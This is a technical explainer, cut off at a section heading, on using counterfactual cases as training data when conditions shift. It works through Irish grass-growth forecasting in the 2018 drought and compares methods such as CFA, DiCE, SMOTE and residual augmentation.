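# Counterfactual cases as training data for prediction under distribution shift

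## Why past data fail in unusual conditions, and what a counterfactual case is

Machine-learning models predict by generalising from past records, and their accuracy often falls when conditions differ from those in the records. One proposed remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds counterfactual cases to the training data. A counterfactual case is a copy of a real record, altered to show what an observer would have recorded had some of the conditions been different. The idea draws on research into explaining models' decisions and on the statistical study of cause and effect. Researchers have tried it on tabular data, text, images and robots.

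Ireland's summer of 2018 is an example of the problem. Irish dairy farming depends on grass, which grows faster as the weather warms, up to about 25°C. In 2018 the heat came without rain. *The Beast from the East and drought of summer 2018* (Noone, Noone and colleagues, 2024) reports that May to July were the driest three months at Phoenix Park in Dublin since at least 1850, on an index that compares rainfall with evaporation. Shannon Airport reached 32°C, and by mid-July the soil at Dublin Airport was close to the driest it can get. Grass growth, which normally peaks in summer, fell to near zero. Farmers' feed and forage costs rose by €500 million over the year, partly because of a long winter and a cold spring before the drought.

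*Handling Climate Change Using Counterfactuals* (Temraz, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that predicts the coming week's grass growth on individual farms. The model finds the 30 past records most similar to the new week and averages their grass growth. Each record includes the farm, the time of year, the amount of grass standing, the rainfall, the temperature and the solar radiation. The training set had 36,529 records from 2013 to 2016. In roughly one in ten of these, temperature, rainfall or sunshine was more than two standard deviations from the average for that week of the year. These unusual records include cold snaps and downpours as well as heat and dry spells, so only some of them can be droughts. Most of the 30 records nearest to a hot week in July 2018 are therefore likely to be from warm weeks with moist soil, when the grass grew well.

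Learned models can sometimes predict well beyond their records, as recent work in weather forecasting shows. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that three AI forecasting models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, with larger errors the further a record was broken. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, then tested four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes rather than a single one. These beat the leading physics-based system on record heat and cold at almost every lead time, though their advantage on wind faded for records broken by wider margins. They explain the earlier result partly as a statistical effect. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect average looks too low when checked only against events that turned out extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform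 numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar result for heat but does not rule out limits on extrapolation. The grass model also predicts an average, so the same statistical effect may explain part of its error in 2018, while the rest depends on what had changed.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data the model is used on. A model predicts a label y from inputs x. Their joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y), and the usual forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

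In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian", but the brightness and contrast are unlike anything in the training set.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines *label shift* as a change in the class frequencies p(y) while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a symptom is 20 times as common among people with a disease as among people without it. If 1 patient in 100 has the disease, a patient with the symptom has about a 17% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the rate to 1 in 10, the chance rises to about 69%. A model trained before the epidemic will still estimate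 about 17% for the same symptom, so it will flag too few patients with the disease.

In a *concept shift*, the relation p(y|x) changes. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied them in Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and their decomposition method attributed 89% of the drop to the changed relation. People with the same recorded schooling and occupation earned different amounts in the two places.

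Real shifts combine different forms of shift. Covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that neither is sufficient alone for common tasks. The distinction still matters here because added cases are much more likely to help with some forms of shift than with others.

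Counterfactual cases should in principle work well against a covariate shift. The old relation between inputs and labels still holds, so an altered record that falls in the thinly covered region is a valid training example if its label is right. Under a label shift, extra cases of the class that has become common will push the model in the right direction, but giving more weight to the existing records of that class does much the same with less work. A concept shift is harder to handle because labels that follow the old relation train the model to reproduce it, and adding more of them may only reinforce the error. Extra cases can help there only if whoever makes them knows something about the new relation from outside the data.

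The drought is more than a covariate shift toward hotter, drier weather. It also at least partly changes the relation between the model's inputs and the label, because the grass records don't include soil moisture. A week at 27°C with water in the ground and a week at 27°C after two months of drought can have similar recorded features but opposite outcomes.

A changed relation between inputs and outcome seems to be common in tabular data. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points from one to the other, and in at least 80% of the pairs the changed relation accounted for most of the loss. They suspect that missing variables are the cause. The exception was a shift over time, in US health-coverage records from 2010 to 2017, where the changed relation accounted for only 13% of a smaller loss. This is mildly encouraging for predicting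 next year from last year. Liu and colleagues warn that in severe cases the training data may not be informative about the new relation at all, and that it is better to record the missing variable or collect data from the new setting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of the same study, that algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

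### Two senses of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" came into machine learning from two lines of research. One is explanation research, where it means the nearest case that gets a different outcome from the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such cases to tell people why an automated system had turned them down. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Formally, for a model h and a record x, the counterfactual is the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) being the desired outcome.

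*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that such a statement is always true of the model, because it uses the model's actual output. It may not be true of anything else. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses no causal model and treats the features as if they were independent of one another. They argue that this is good enough for an explanation, since accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to a lay person. But it can lead to odd advice, as in an example from *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025), where a loan applicant's nearest counterfactual is younger and has more education.

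In causal modelling, a counterfactual is the outcome the same unit would have had under an intervention, with the unit's background facts held fixed. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, computes it in three steps. *Abduction* infers the unobserved background factors from the observed record. *Action* sets the chosen feature to its new value, overriding its usual causes. *Prediction* then uses the model to recompute everything that depends on that feature.

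The first step ties the answer to one particular case. Pearl's illustration is a room in which fire breaks out if and only if someone strikes a match and there is oxygen. Suppose one fair coin decides both, so that the match and the oxygen are either both present or both absent. Across all rooms, striking a match would start a fire half the time. But in a room with no fire, the coin must have come up the wrong way, so there is no oxygen and striking a match would have done nothing. Average effects, even when measured carefully, are therefore not enough to label an altered copy of an individual record.

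The two senses can give different answers about the same record. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000, so the applicant falls $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 with the same balance, or a balance of $30,000 with the same salary. But suppose each person's balance is 30% of their salary plus a personal amount, which abduction puts at $2,500 for this applicant. Raising the salary to $85,000 would then bring the balance to $28,000, and the applicant would qualify.

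| Version of the record | Salary | Balance | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | Refusal |
| Nearest counterfactual (salary only) | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 | Loan |
| Salary of $85,000, balance left alone | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | Refusal |
| Salary of $85,000, savings respond | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | Loan |

The last two rows start from the same person and the same raise but have opposite labels. The nearest counterfactual in the second row is also an odd record. At a salary of $100,000, this applicant would have had $32,500 in the bank, so the row describes a different person who saves less. The two senses of "counterfactual" coincide when the altered features don't affect the other features, which Karimi and colleagues consider unrealistic for most sets of features.

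The causal sense is the one that fits a counterfactual case as defined above, but it requires the equations that link the features and an account of the unobserved factors, which few people with a table of farm records have. Fatemi and colleagues contrast two ways to bring about the change, intervention and *backtracking*. Backtracking leaves the causal laws alone and alters the background conditions until the desired change follows. For a drought, setting rainfall to zero by intervention leaves the clouds as they were, whereas backtracking may bring in the high-pressure system that keeps rain away, which also increases sunshine and temperature.

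Most methods for making counterfactual cases come from explanation research, where the model's own prediction determines the outcome of each case. Those predictions are of little use as training labels, because the model would be learning from its own output. Temraz and colleagues, who took their methods from explanation research, raise the possibility that the needs of explanation and training will diverge.

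### Cases that change the label and cases that keep it

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, imagine a farmer whose forecast is 23 tons of grass. In one version of the story, doubling the fertilizer would raise the yield to 28 tons. In another, the yield would stay at 23 tons even with twice the fertilizer. As training data, the first is a label-changing counterfactual: the correct label differs from that of the original record. The second keeps its label, and comes close to what a label-preserving counterfactual is, a case in which someone alters a feature that should not matter and leaves the label alone. (Fertilizer may matter in general and merely fail to help on this farm.)

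A label-changing case highlights a feature that affects the label, and can add data where past records are sparse. The drought example needs a label-changing case, such as an ordinary July week altered so that the ground is dry and growth is near zero. A label-preserving case weakens the link between the label and a spurious feature, which is one that correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. If nearly all the pedestrians in a set of photographs appear in daylight, adding darkened copies still labelled "pedestrian" makes the model less likely to rely on brightness.

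Keeping a label that should have changed trains the model to ignore something important, and changing one that should have stayed the same teaches it a dependence that does not exist. A person can usually see which label is right for an altered photograph, but this is much harder with tables. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) singles out the difficulty of ensuring that the outcome stays constant when one alters the features. In the fertilizer example, the alteration is identical in both versions, and only evidence from the field can show which label is correct.

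### From a record to a test

Methods vary a good deal in detail, but the work follows the same order:

1. Choose a real record, for instance a warm July week on one farm with normal growth.
2. Alter some of its features, here by lowering the rainfall and raising the solar radiation.
3. Assign a label to the altered copy. It may come from an expert, a physical model, a similar real record or another prediction model.
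4. Filter out copies that could not occur or whose labels are doubtful.
5. Train the model on the original records together with the copies that remain.
6. Test it on real records from the changed conditions, none of which played a part in the earlier steps.

Synthetic data for rare events come more often from generative models than from counterfactual cases. A generative model learns the overall pattern of the data, including its extremes, and produces new samples from it. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) surveys this approach. A counterfactual case is an altered copy of one identifiable record, so a reader can compare the copy with the original and judge whether the change and the label make sense together.

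Synthetic cases are made from old records, so it is unclear why they would improve predictions in new conditions. When Temraz and colleagues found that such cases reduced the grass model's error in some of the disrupted months of 2018, the result at first struck them as "somewhat magical". An altered copy of a 2015 record contains what was in the records of 2013 to 2016, plus whatever knowledge went into altering and labelling it. If those records held almost nothing about hot, dry conditions, the useful information must have come from the choice of alteration or the label. Alternatively, the information may have been in the records, but averaging the 30 nearest weeks did not recover it. The copies may also have added nothing, and the improvement may have come from how the comparison was set up.

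## How counterfactual cases are built from historical records

Temraz and colleagues made their altered copies mainly with Counterfactual Augmentation (CFA), which finds pairs of real records that are nearly alike but belong to different classes, and uses the difference within each pair as a template for altering other records. Keane and Smyth devised the technique in 2020 to explain models' decisions. Temraz and Keane (2021) used it in *Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation* to produce extra cases of a rare class, such as sick cows in a mostly healthy herd.

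### Copying a difference from one record to another

CFA needs a boundary between common and rare records. For the cows, it separates healthy from sick. Grass growth is a number with no classes, so Temraz and colleagues drew the boundary by weather, at the two-standard-deviation threshold for unusual records.

The method first finds native counterfactual pairs, each made up of a common record *c* and a rare record *r* that match on all but one or two features. Two measurements are seldom identical, so Temraz and Keane allow a tolerance of 10% of the feature's standard deviation. If weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 2°C, then 17.0°C and 17.1°C match, but 17.0°C and 17.5°C do not. Keane and Smyth found that such pairs made up less than 1% of the records in most datasets, and only about 5% with some tolerance.

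CFA then takes each common record that belongs to no pair, *u*, and finds the most similar common record that does belong to one. The measure of similarity is Euclidean distance:

d(u, c) = √ Σⱼ (uⱼ − cⱼ)²

Features with large numbers, such as kilograms of grass, dominate this distance unless someone rescales them first.

Last, CFA builds the synthetic case *s* one feature at a time:

- sⱼ = rⱼ if *c* and *r* differ on feature j
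- sⱼ = uⱼ if *c* and *r* match on feature j

The new case then joins the training set as a member of the rare class. In Temraz and Keane's example, a healthy cow and a sick cow have the same breed, age and milk yield but different medical histories. A third cow, also healthy, resembles the first. The synthetic cow combines the third cow's breed, age and yield with the sick cow's medical history, and is labelled "ill". Temraz and Keane add that the underlying model still has to verify the class. This check is weak because people make such cases when the model is bad at recognising the rare class.

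For data augmentation, the record *u* must come from the training data, as Temraz and Keane state explicitly. Otherwise, details of the test year could slip into the training set. Explanation research starts from a new query to the model instead, and Temraz and colleagues still call *u* a "test case" when they describe the grass version.

The limit of two differences also comes from explanation research, where people find explanations with few changes easier to follow. Temraz and Keane keep it partly because features often depend on one another, and a template that changes only two of them is less likely to break those dependencies.

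Under the limit of two differing features, a hot, dry, sunny drought week cannot be paired with an ordinary week, because the two differ in all three weather variables. Temraz and Keane (2025), in *Augmenting The Weather*, illustrate the method with a drought pair that itself exceeds the limit, since it differs in rainfall, temperature and year. Their pseudocode has no limit and matches every ordinary record with its nearest rare one. If the program they ran had followed it exactly, there would have been no unpaired records to alter, so the program must have included some further condition.

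### An example with two farms

This example uses invented numbers. Farm A has an ordinary July week and a rare one, and Farm B has only an ordinary week. Suppose the standard deviation is 2°C for temperature and 200 kg for grass cover (the amount of standing grass). Farm A's two weeks then match on both features and differ only in rainfall and solar radiation.

| Feature | Farm A, ordinary week (*c*) | Farm A, rare week (*r*) | Farm B, ordinary week (*u*) | Farm B, synthetic week (*s*) |
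|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of the year | 28 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Grass cover (kg per hectare) | 700 | 710 | 820 | 820 |
| Temperature (°C) | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Rainfall (mm) | 22 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Solar radiation (MJ per m² per day) | 16 | 24 | 15 | 24 |
| Growth (kg per hectare per day) | 70 | 20 | 90 | ? |

Farm B's synthetic week keeps its own date, grass cover and temperature, and takes its rainfall and sunshine from Farm A's rare week.

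That week is rare because of its sunshine. If solar radiation averages 16 with a standard deviation of 3.5, a value of 24 is 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The lack of rain alone might not have made the week rare. Rainfall cannot go below zero, so if it averages 20 mm with a standard deviation of 12 mm, a completely dry week is only 1.7 standard deviations below the average. When rainfall varies that much, the two-standard-deviation rule can select weeks for heavy rain but not for dryness, so a dry week enters the rare group only if its temperature or sunshine is extreme.

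CFA does not target drought specifically. Of the extreme values in the 2013–2018 grass records, 44% were for rainfall, 38% for temperature and 18% for solar radiation. If the paired record nearest to Farm B's week were matched with a record of a downpour, the synthetic week would be wet.

Every feature value in the synthetic week appears in some real record. CFA can therefore combine an old heatwave with a farm that never recorded one, but it cannot produce a week hotter than any in the data. This is a serious restriction for a drought worse than those on record.

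Because pairs are scarce, a few rare records also supply the values for many synthetic ones. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 common records each have a different rare partner. The other 9,900 then draw on those 100 partners, so each partner's values appear in 99 synthetic cases on average. A typing error in one of those values would be copied into as many cases. Farmers entered the grass data themselves, and cleaning cut the dataset from 138,970 records to 70,091. Temraz and colleagues warn that some of the remaining extremes could still be mistakes.

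### The growth value of a synthetic week

The question mark in the table stands for the label. Temraz and colleagues do not say how they set it. Temraz and Keane do not explain this in their 2025 paper either, writing only that growth on the second farm "will also be low".

An example from Temraz and colleagues hints that growth is a feature like any other. They describe a pair in which an ordinary week with moderate sunshine and growth becomes a rare week with very high sunshine and very low growth, and they count these as the two differences. If growth is a feature, CFA copies it from the rare record along with the sunshine, and Farm B's synthetic week gets a growth of 20. But growth then counts as one of the two permitted differences, so only one weather variable can change, and Farm A's two weeks would no longer be a valid pair.

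Another reasonable choice is to carry over the change in growth instead of its level. Growth on Farm A fell by 50 between the ordinary week and the rare one, so Farm B's would fall from 90 to 40:

- copying the level: 20
- carrying over the change: 90 + (20 − 70) = 40

The 20 kg gap is about as large as the grass model's average error over all of 2018. The model averages the 30 most similar records, so the gap's effect on the forecast depends on how many of those records are synthetic. If 10 of them were cases like this one, the choice of rule would change the forecast by nearly 7 kg.

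Copying the level ignores whatever makes Farm B more productive, which is sensible if the drought is severe enough to stop growth everywhere, as it nearly did in July 2018. Carrying over the change preserves Farm B's advantage, which makes more sense in a mild dry spell, but it can give impossible answers, such as −10 for a farm whose ordinary growth was 40. Carrying over the proportion avoids negative values and would put Farm B at about 26. The records alone are not enough to determine which rule is right, since they contain no dry week on Farm B.

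### Searching for a change in the model's output

Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, needs no native pairs. It searches for altered feature values that change a model's output. It extends the approach of Wachter and colleagues by asking for several cases that differ from one another, instead of only the nearest one. In outline, for a model f, a record x and a desired output y\*, the search looks for k cases x′₁, …, x′ₖ that minimise

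(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(x′ᵢ), y\*) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(x′ᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(x′₁, …, x′ₖ)

The loss is high when the model does not give a case the desired output. The next term, weighted by λ₁, penalises distance from the original record, and the last, weighted by λ₂, rewards variety among the cases. Variety is useful in explanations because someone refused a loan may be able to ask for less money but not to change jobs.

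None of these terms compares a candidate with the rest of the data. The distance is measured only to the record x, so a candidate can be close to x and still be unlike any real case. A search starting from Farm B's ordinary week might raise the solar radiation to 24 and leave the rainfall at 25 mm, although very sunny weeks are usually dry. Restricting each feature to its recorded range would not prevent this, because only the combination of values is odd. The diversity term can make odd combinations more likely by rewarding candidates that differ from one another in unusual ways. The model's output does not reliably reveal these cases either, because a model can give a confident prediction for inputs unlike any in its training data.

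Temraz and Keane call this "blind" perturbation and say that it sometimes produces invalid cases outside the distribution of the data. They designed a competing method, but their criticism follows from DiCE's objective. The same freedom is also an advantage, because DiCE can generate values that no past record contains.

Whether a week is rare depends only on its weather, so the smallest change that crosses the weather boundary is to push one weather variable just past two standard deviations. For Farm B, that could mean raising solar radiation alone, from 15 to slightly above 23. A request for several diverse cases might add a week that is just cold enough to count as rare and another that is just wet enough. Such cases are likely to be mild extremes. They also lack a value for grass growth, as CFA cases do, because the search looks only for a change of weather group.

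### Interpolating between records

Both methods are newer than the standard way of adding rare cases, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), which dates from 2002. SMOTE picks a rare record *r* and one of its nearest rare neighbours *n*, typically out of five, according to *Bayesian network-based over-sampling method (BOSME) with application to indirect cost-sensitive learning*. It then places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

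new case = r + δ(n − r), with δ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If one dry week had no rain and solar radiation of 24, and its neighbour had 6 mm of rain and solar radiation of 20, then δ = 0.25 would give a week with 1.5 mm of rain and solar radiation of 23. The new case belongs to the rare class because both source records do. If growth is one of the columns, the formula interpolates it too. A SMOTE case has no single original, so it is not a counterfactual case as defined earlier.

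SMOTE does not account for where the common records lie. This matters for the grass data because the rare group contains opposite extremes. Suppose one rare July week was cold, at 11°C with a growth of 30, and another was scorched, at 23°C with a growth of 20. The point halfway between them is a week at 17°C with a growth of 25, but grass normally grows well at 17°C, so SMOTE would have added a false record in the middle of the ordinary weeks. Choosing near neighbours makes such a blend unlikely when there are many rare records, but the risk rises as they become fewer, which is when people most want to add more.

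CFA-SMOTE, which Temraz and Keane introduced in the 2025 paper, combines the two approaches. CFA first makes a set of synthetic rare cases from the unpaired common records. SMOTE then interpolates only between those synthetic cases:

new case = s + δ(s\* − s)

Here *s* is a CFA case and *s*\* is one of its nearest neighbours among the other CFA cases. The real rare records affect the result only through the values copied from them. Temraz and Keane reason that CFA cases lie near the boundary between the two groups, where extra examples should help most, and that SMOTE will create less noise if it starts from them.

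Suppose, in the same invented example, that a third farm, Farm C, also uses Farm A's pair as its template. Its synthetic week is week 27, with 640 kg of grass cover, 17.2°C, no rain and solar radiation of 24. Interpolating halfway between this week and Farm B's synthetic week gives week 28, with 730 kg of cover, 16.8°C, no rain and solar radiation of 24. Rainfall and solar radiation stay the same because both synthetic weeks took them from the same rare record. In such cases, interpolation adds variety among farms and dates but none in the extreme weather. It also repeats any mistake in the CFA labels. If both farms had copied a growth of 20 from Farm A, every case on the line between them would also have a growth of 20. The farm's identity is also hard to interpolate, because SMOTE was designed for continuous features and there is no farm halfway between B and C.

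Almeida and Bacao's Counterfactual SMOTE is a different method despite its similar name. It also draws a line between two records, but from a common record to a rare one. According to a press notice, TranSpread's *New AI meA groundbreaking machine learning technique, Counterfactual* (2025), the method runs a binary search along this line, guided by a k-nearest-neighbours (k-NN) classifier. The classifier assigns a point to the class most frequent among the records closest to it. The aim is to create a new case near the boundary but on the rare side.

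The binary search starts at the midpoint between the common record and the rare one. If the classifier puts the midpoint in the rare class, the next try is closer to the common record; otherwise, it is closer to the rare one. Each try halves the remaining stretch, so five tries narrow the boundary's location to 1/32 of the original line. The result is a counterfactual of the common record because it shows roughly how far that record would have to move toward the rare one before the classifier's output changed.

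On the line between Farm A's two weeks, a point 60% of the way to the rare week has 8.8 mm of rain and solar radiation of 20.8. CFA would have copied the rare values. The new values are less extreme and may not occur in any real record. The label is also less certain, because it depends on the classifier's output close to the boundary, where classifiers make most of their mistakes. TranSpread reports that the search keeps new cases within "minority-safe" zones, but the same classifier determines which zones are safe.

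### Reusing the model's error

These methods were designed for classes or leave the numeric label open. Mohebbi, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression*, give an explicit rule for numbers. They fit a model to the training data and treat each outcome as the sum of two parts: what the model predicts and what it misses. The second part, the residual, stands for everything about the case that the features do not record. Their method alters some of the features, predicts again, and adds the old residual to the new prediction:

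- residual: ẑ = y − ĝ(x)
- new label: y′ = ĝ(x′) + ẑ

Their example is a house that sold for more than the model predicted because one buyer was in a hurry. A different garage finish would change the predicted price but not the buyer's urgency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the house sold for $320,000 and the model predicted $300,000, a residual of $20,000. If the model predicts $308,000 for the same house with a better garage finish, adding the $20,000 residual gives the synthetic house a price of $328,000.

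This follows Pearl's three steps: calculating the residual is abduction, altering the features is action, and predicting again with the same residual is prediction. Mohebbi and colleagues prove that the result is the true counterfactual under certain conditions. The main one is that the unrecorded influences Z are independent of the altered features X_P once the unaltered features X_R are known:

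P(Z | X_P, X_R) = P(Z | X_R)

The residual may still depend on the features that stay fixed. For example, expensive houses can have larger errors than cheap ones, as long as the features that make them expensive stay fixed.

Mohebbi and colleagues use two filters to find features that are safe to alter. One is the PC algorithm, a standard procedure that uses patterns of statistical independence to infer which variables are directly linked. It excludes any feature directly linked to the residual. The other filter excludes features that are strongly correlated with the residual. If no features remain, the method makes no synthetic cases.

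The filters work better on some datasets than others. Mohebbi and colleagues measured how much information features shared with the residuals of a tree-based model. In house-price data, the rejected features shared 2.75 times as much as the accepted ones. In satellite data the ratio was only 1.11, and even the accepted features shared far more information with the residuals than accepted features did in any of the other eight datasets. Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that the PC algorithm can fail when an unrecorded factor affects both a feature and the outcome, and that a correlation test can miss curved relationships.

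The method multiplies each feature it alters by a random factor between 1 − p and 1 + p. In Mohebbi and colleagues' tuning, the most frequent best settings were a p of 0.7, two altered features at a time and 1.25 synthetic records for each real one. They standardise the features first, which usually means expressing each value as a number of standard deviations from the average. Multiplication therefore changes values near the average only slightly, but can change extreme values a lot. With a p of 0.7, an average of 20 mm and a standard deviation of 12 mm, Farm B's 25 mm of rain could become anything from 21.5 to 28.5 mm, which is still far from a dry week. A value two standard deviations above the average could end up anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 standard deviations above it. The method can therefore produce values beyond the recorded extremes, but only from records that are already unusual.

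The labelling rule depends on the grass model, which has too little data on drought to give a reliable label for Farm B's dry week. Suppose the model predicted a growth of 84 for the ordinary week, so that the actual 90 leaves a residual of 6. Most of the 30 records nearest to the altered week are still ordinary summer weeks, so the model predicts perhaps 75 for it. Adding the residual gives a new label of 81, compared with 20 or 40 under the two rules for CFA.

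The residual is suspect here as well. Farm B may have exceeded its forecast because its soil was moist, and a long spell of high pressure would reduce both the week's rain and soil moisture. An unrecorded common cause like this violates the independence condition. Keeping the residual of 6 would mean assuming that the soil had stayed moist.

Even under ordinary conditions, the estimated residual is the true residual plus the model's own error, g(x) − ĝ(x), where g is the true average outcome for those features. A model that fits poorly leaves part of the features' real effect in the residual. A very flexible model can fit its training records so closely that their residuals nearly vanish. The new labels are then almost pure predictions, and the model learns from its own output. Even so, in Mohebbi and colleagues' comparison on three datasets, recalculating the label reduced error more than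 leaving the original label in place.

Mohebbi and colleagues finish by testing whether the synthetic cases improve predictions. They split the training data into several parts, train models with and without the synthetic cases, and compare the models on records held out from training. They keep the synthetic cases only if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results, finds a statistically significant improvement. This guards against making predictions worse in familiar conditions. But the held-out records come from the same period as the rest, so passing the test is little evidence that the synthetic cases would improve predictions for a drought that those records do not contain.

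The six methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it keeps | What it changes | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | The altered record's values for every feature on which the native pair matches | One or two features, copied from the pair's rare record | The rare record's class; no stated rule for growth |
| DiCE | As much of the original record as the search allows | Whichever features change the model's output | The model's output; no stated rule for growth |
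| SMOTE | Values that two rare records share | All other features, by interpolation | The class of the two rare records |
| CFA-SMOTE | Values that two CFA cases share | All other features, by interpolation | The class assumed for the CFA cases |
| Counterfactual SMOTE | Values that a common and a rare record share | All other features, moved part of the way toward the rare record | A k-NN classifier |
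| Residual augmentation | The model's original error, and the features linked to it | Features that appear unrelated to the error, by a limited percentage | The model's new prediction plus its original error |

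## What theory says about when the added cases can help

An altered copy of an old record adds only the assumption that a change would have had the same effect in that record as it had in another. It contains no new observation. When CFA gives Farm B a dry week modelled on Farm A's, the label is right only if dryness affects the two farms alike. The new information comes from this *transfer assumption*, so the quality of the added cases depends on how well it holds.

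### Effects that add and effects that interact

A model with two features shows when the assumption holds. Suppose that grass growth y depends only on soil and weather. Let s be 1 on sandy soil and 0 on clay, and let d be 1 in a dry week and 0 in an ordinary one. With invented numbers:

y = 70 + 20s − 50d + δsd

In an ordinary week the clay farm grows 70 kg per hectare per day and the sandy farm, which drains better, grows 90. Dryness costs the clay farm 50. The last term is the *interaction*, where δ is the additional effect of dryness on sandy soil. Suppose the records cover everything except a dry week on the sandy farm. Carrying over the clay farm's change gives that week a label of

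90 + (20 − 70) = 40

The label's error is always the size of the interaction term, δ. If δ = 0, the effects of soil and weather are additive and the label is right. But drought probably reduces growth more in sandy soil, which holds less water than clay. If δ = −15, growth would have been 25 and the label is 15 too high.

| | Ordinary week | Dry week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay farm | 70 | 20 | −50 |
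| Sandy farm, if effects add | 90 | 40 | −50 |
| Sandy farm, if effects interact | 90 | 25 | −65 |

Transfer in the other direction produces the opposite error. A template from the sandy farm would subtract 65 from the clay farm's 70, giving a label of 5 instead of 20. With templates from both kinds of farm, the errors may cancel in the average over all farms, but the forecasts for each kind would still be wrong.

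For soils in between, the error is proportional to the difference in the farms' share of sand. Between a farm with 20% sand and one with 60%, it is 0.4 × 15 = 6 kg. This is a good reason for CFA to take its template from the most similar paired record. However, the grass model's features don't include soil type, so two farms can look alike in the records and respond differently to drought.

The other ways of labelling Farm B's dry week also assume something about the interaction. Copying the level of 20 assumes that drought removes the sandy farm's whole advantage (δ = −20). Carrying over the proportion gives a label of about 26, which is right when effects multiply (δ ≈ −14).

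Someone who assumes that the effects add could fit the additive formula to the three known values, without synthetic cases, and would again get 40. The grass model cannot represent that formula because it only averages similar records. Synthetic cases are a way to build the assumption into a model that cannot represent it directly.

The missing week is an example of *combinatorial shift*, which *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) defines as a shift in which each feature's values are familiar but some combinations are new. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) trained models on cancer cells exposed to one drug at a time and tested them on drug combinations. A neural network that adds up the drugs' separate effects had a lower squared error than a standard network in both of their datasets (1.68 against 2.52 in the first, and 0.73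 against 0.81 in the second). It also did better than the standard network in seven of eight tasks where the inputs were the settings of a machine-learning program. Assuming that effects add up can therefore be better than making no assumption, even when it is only roughly true. Their own method, which allows for interactions, reduced the error further in the first drug dataset, to 1.05, but did worse than the additive network in the second, at 0.82.

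Šola and colleagues can learn about interactions from single-drug records because they study the spread of outcomes as well as the average. If effects multiply, for example, random variation produces a wider spread where the average outcome is higher. They can infer the interaction from this spread only if the random variation passes through the same curve as the drugs' effects. Ordinary measurement error doesn't help, because it is added after the curve is applied.

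### What ordinary records leave open

Unlike soil type, which a farmer could record, some influences remain hidden, and then even unlimited data may not determine what would have happened to an individual record. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this with a small example. Suppose U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome under the first condition is U. Under the second condition, the outcome is U again in one version of the example and 1 − U in another. Both versions give outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 under each condition, so no dataset of separate cases can distinguish them. Yet a case with an outcome of 0.9 under the first condition would have had 0.9 under the second in one version and 0.1 in the other. Similarly, the fields that do best in ordinary weeks might stay the best in a drought, or they might become the worst if their advantage was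 free drainage.

As a remedy for physical systems, the same work proposes keeping the model's old error when the conditions change, which is the rule behind Mohebbi and colleagues' residual augmentation. The work's main example is a boat that an unseen current pushes off course. The difference between the predicted and actual positions shows what the current did, and the rule applies the same drift to a different heading. When effects add, this is the only rule that is exact in every case. When the motor and the current act as separate forces, their interaction is also small over short times, because each changes the other's effect only through the movement it has already caused. In four simulators, the rule raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%.

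If a worn motor delivers only part of each command, no single correction works in every case, because the hidden wear changes how much a command achieves. Drought is more like the worn motor than the current, because the soil affects how much the missing rain matters. The damage also builds up over weeks, so the argument about short times offers little reassurance.

A model that predicts an average can still learn from counterfactual labels that are wrong for individual records, as long as the labels are right on average among cases with the same recorded features. In the example with U, both versions have an average of 0.5 under the new condition, so a model without access to U would learn the same thing from either set of labels. Individual errors bias the predictions when they are all in the same direction, for instance because every template comes from a clay farm and most of the copies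 are for sandy farms.

Estimating average effects from ordinary records requires *overlap*, meaning that every condition of interest occurs at every value of the other features. Invented cases are mainly needed when overlap is missing, as when the records contain no dry weeks on sandy farms. The transfer assumption then takes the place of overlap.

### Counterfactual invariance

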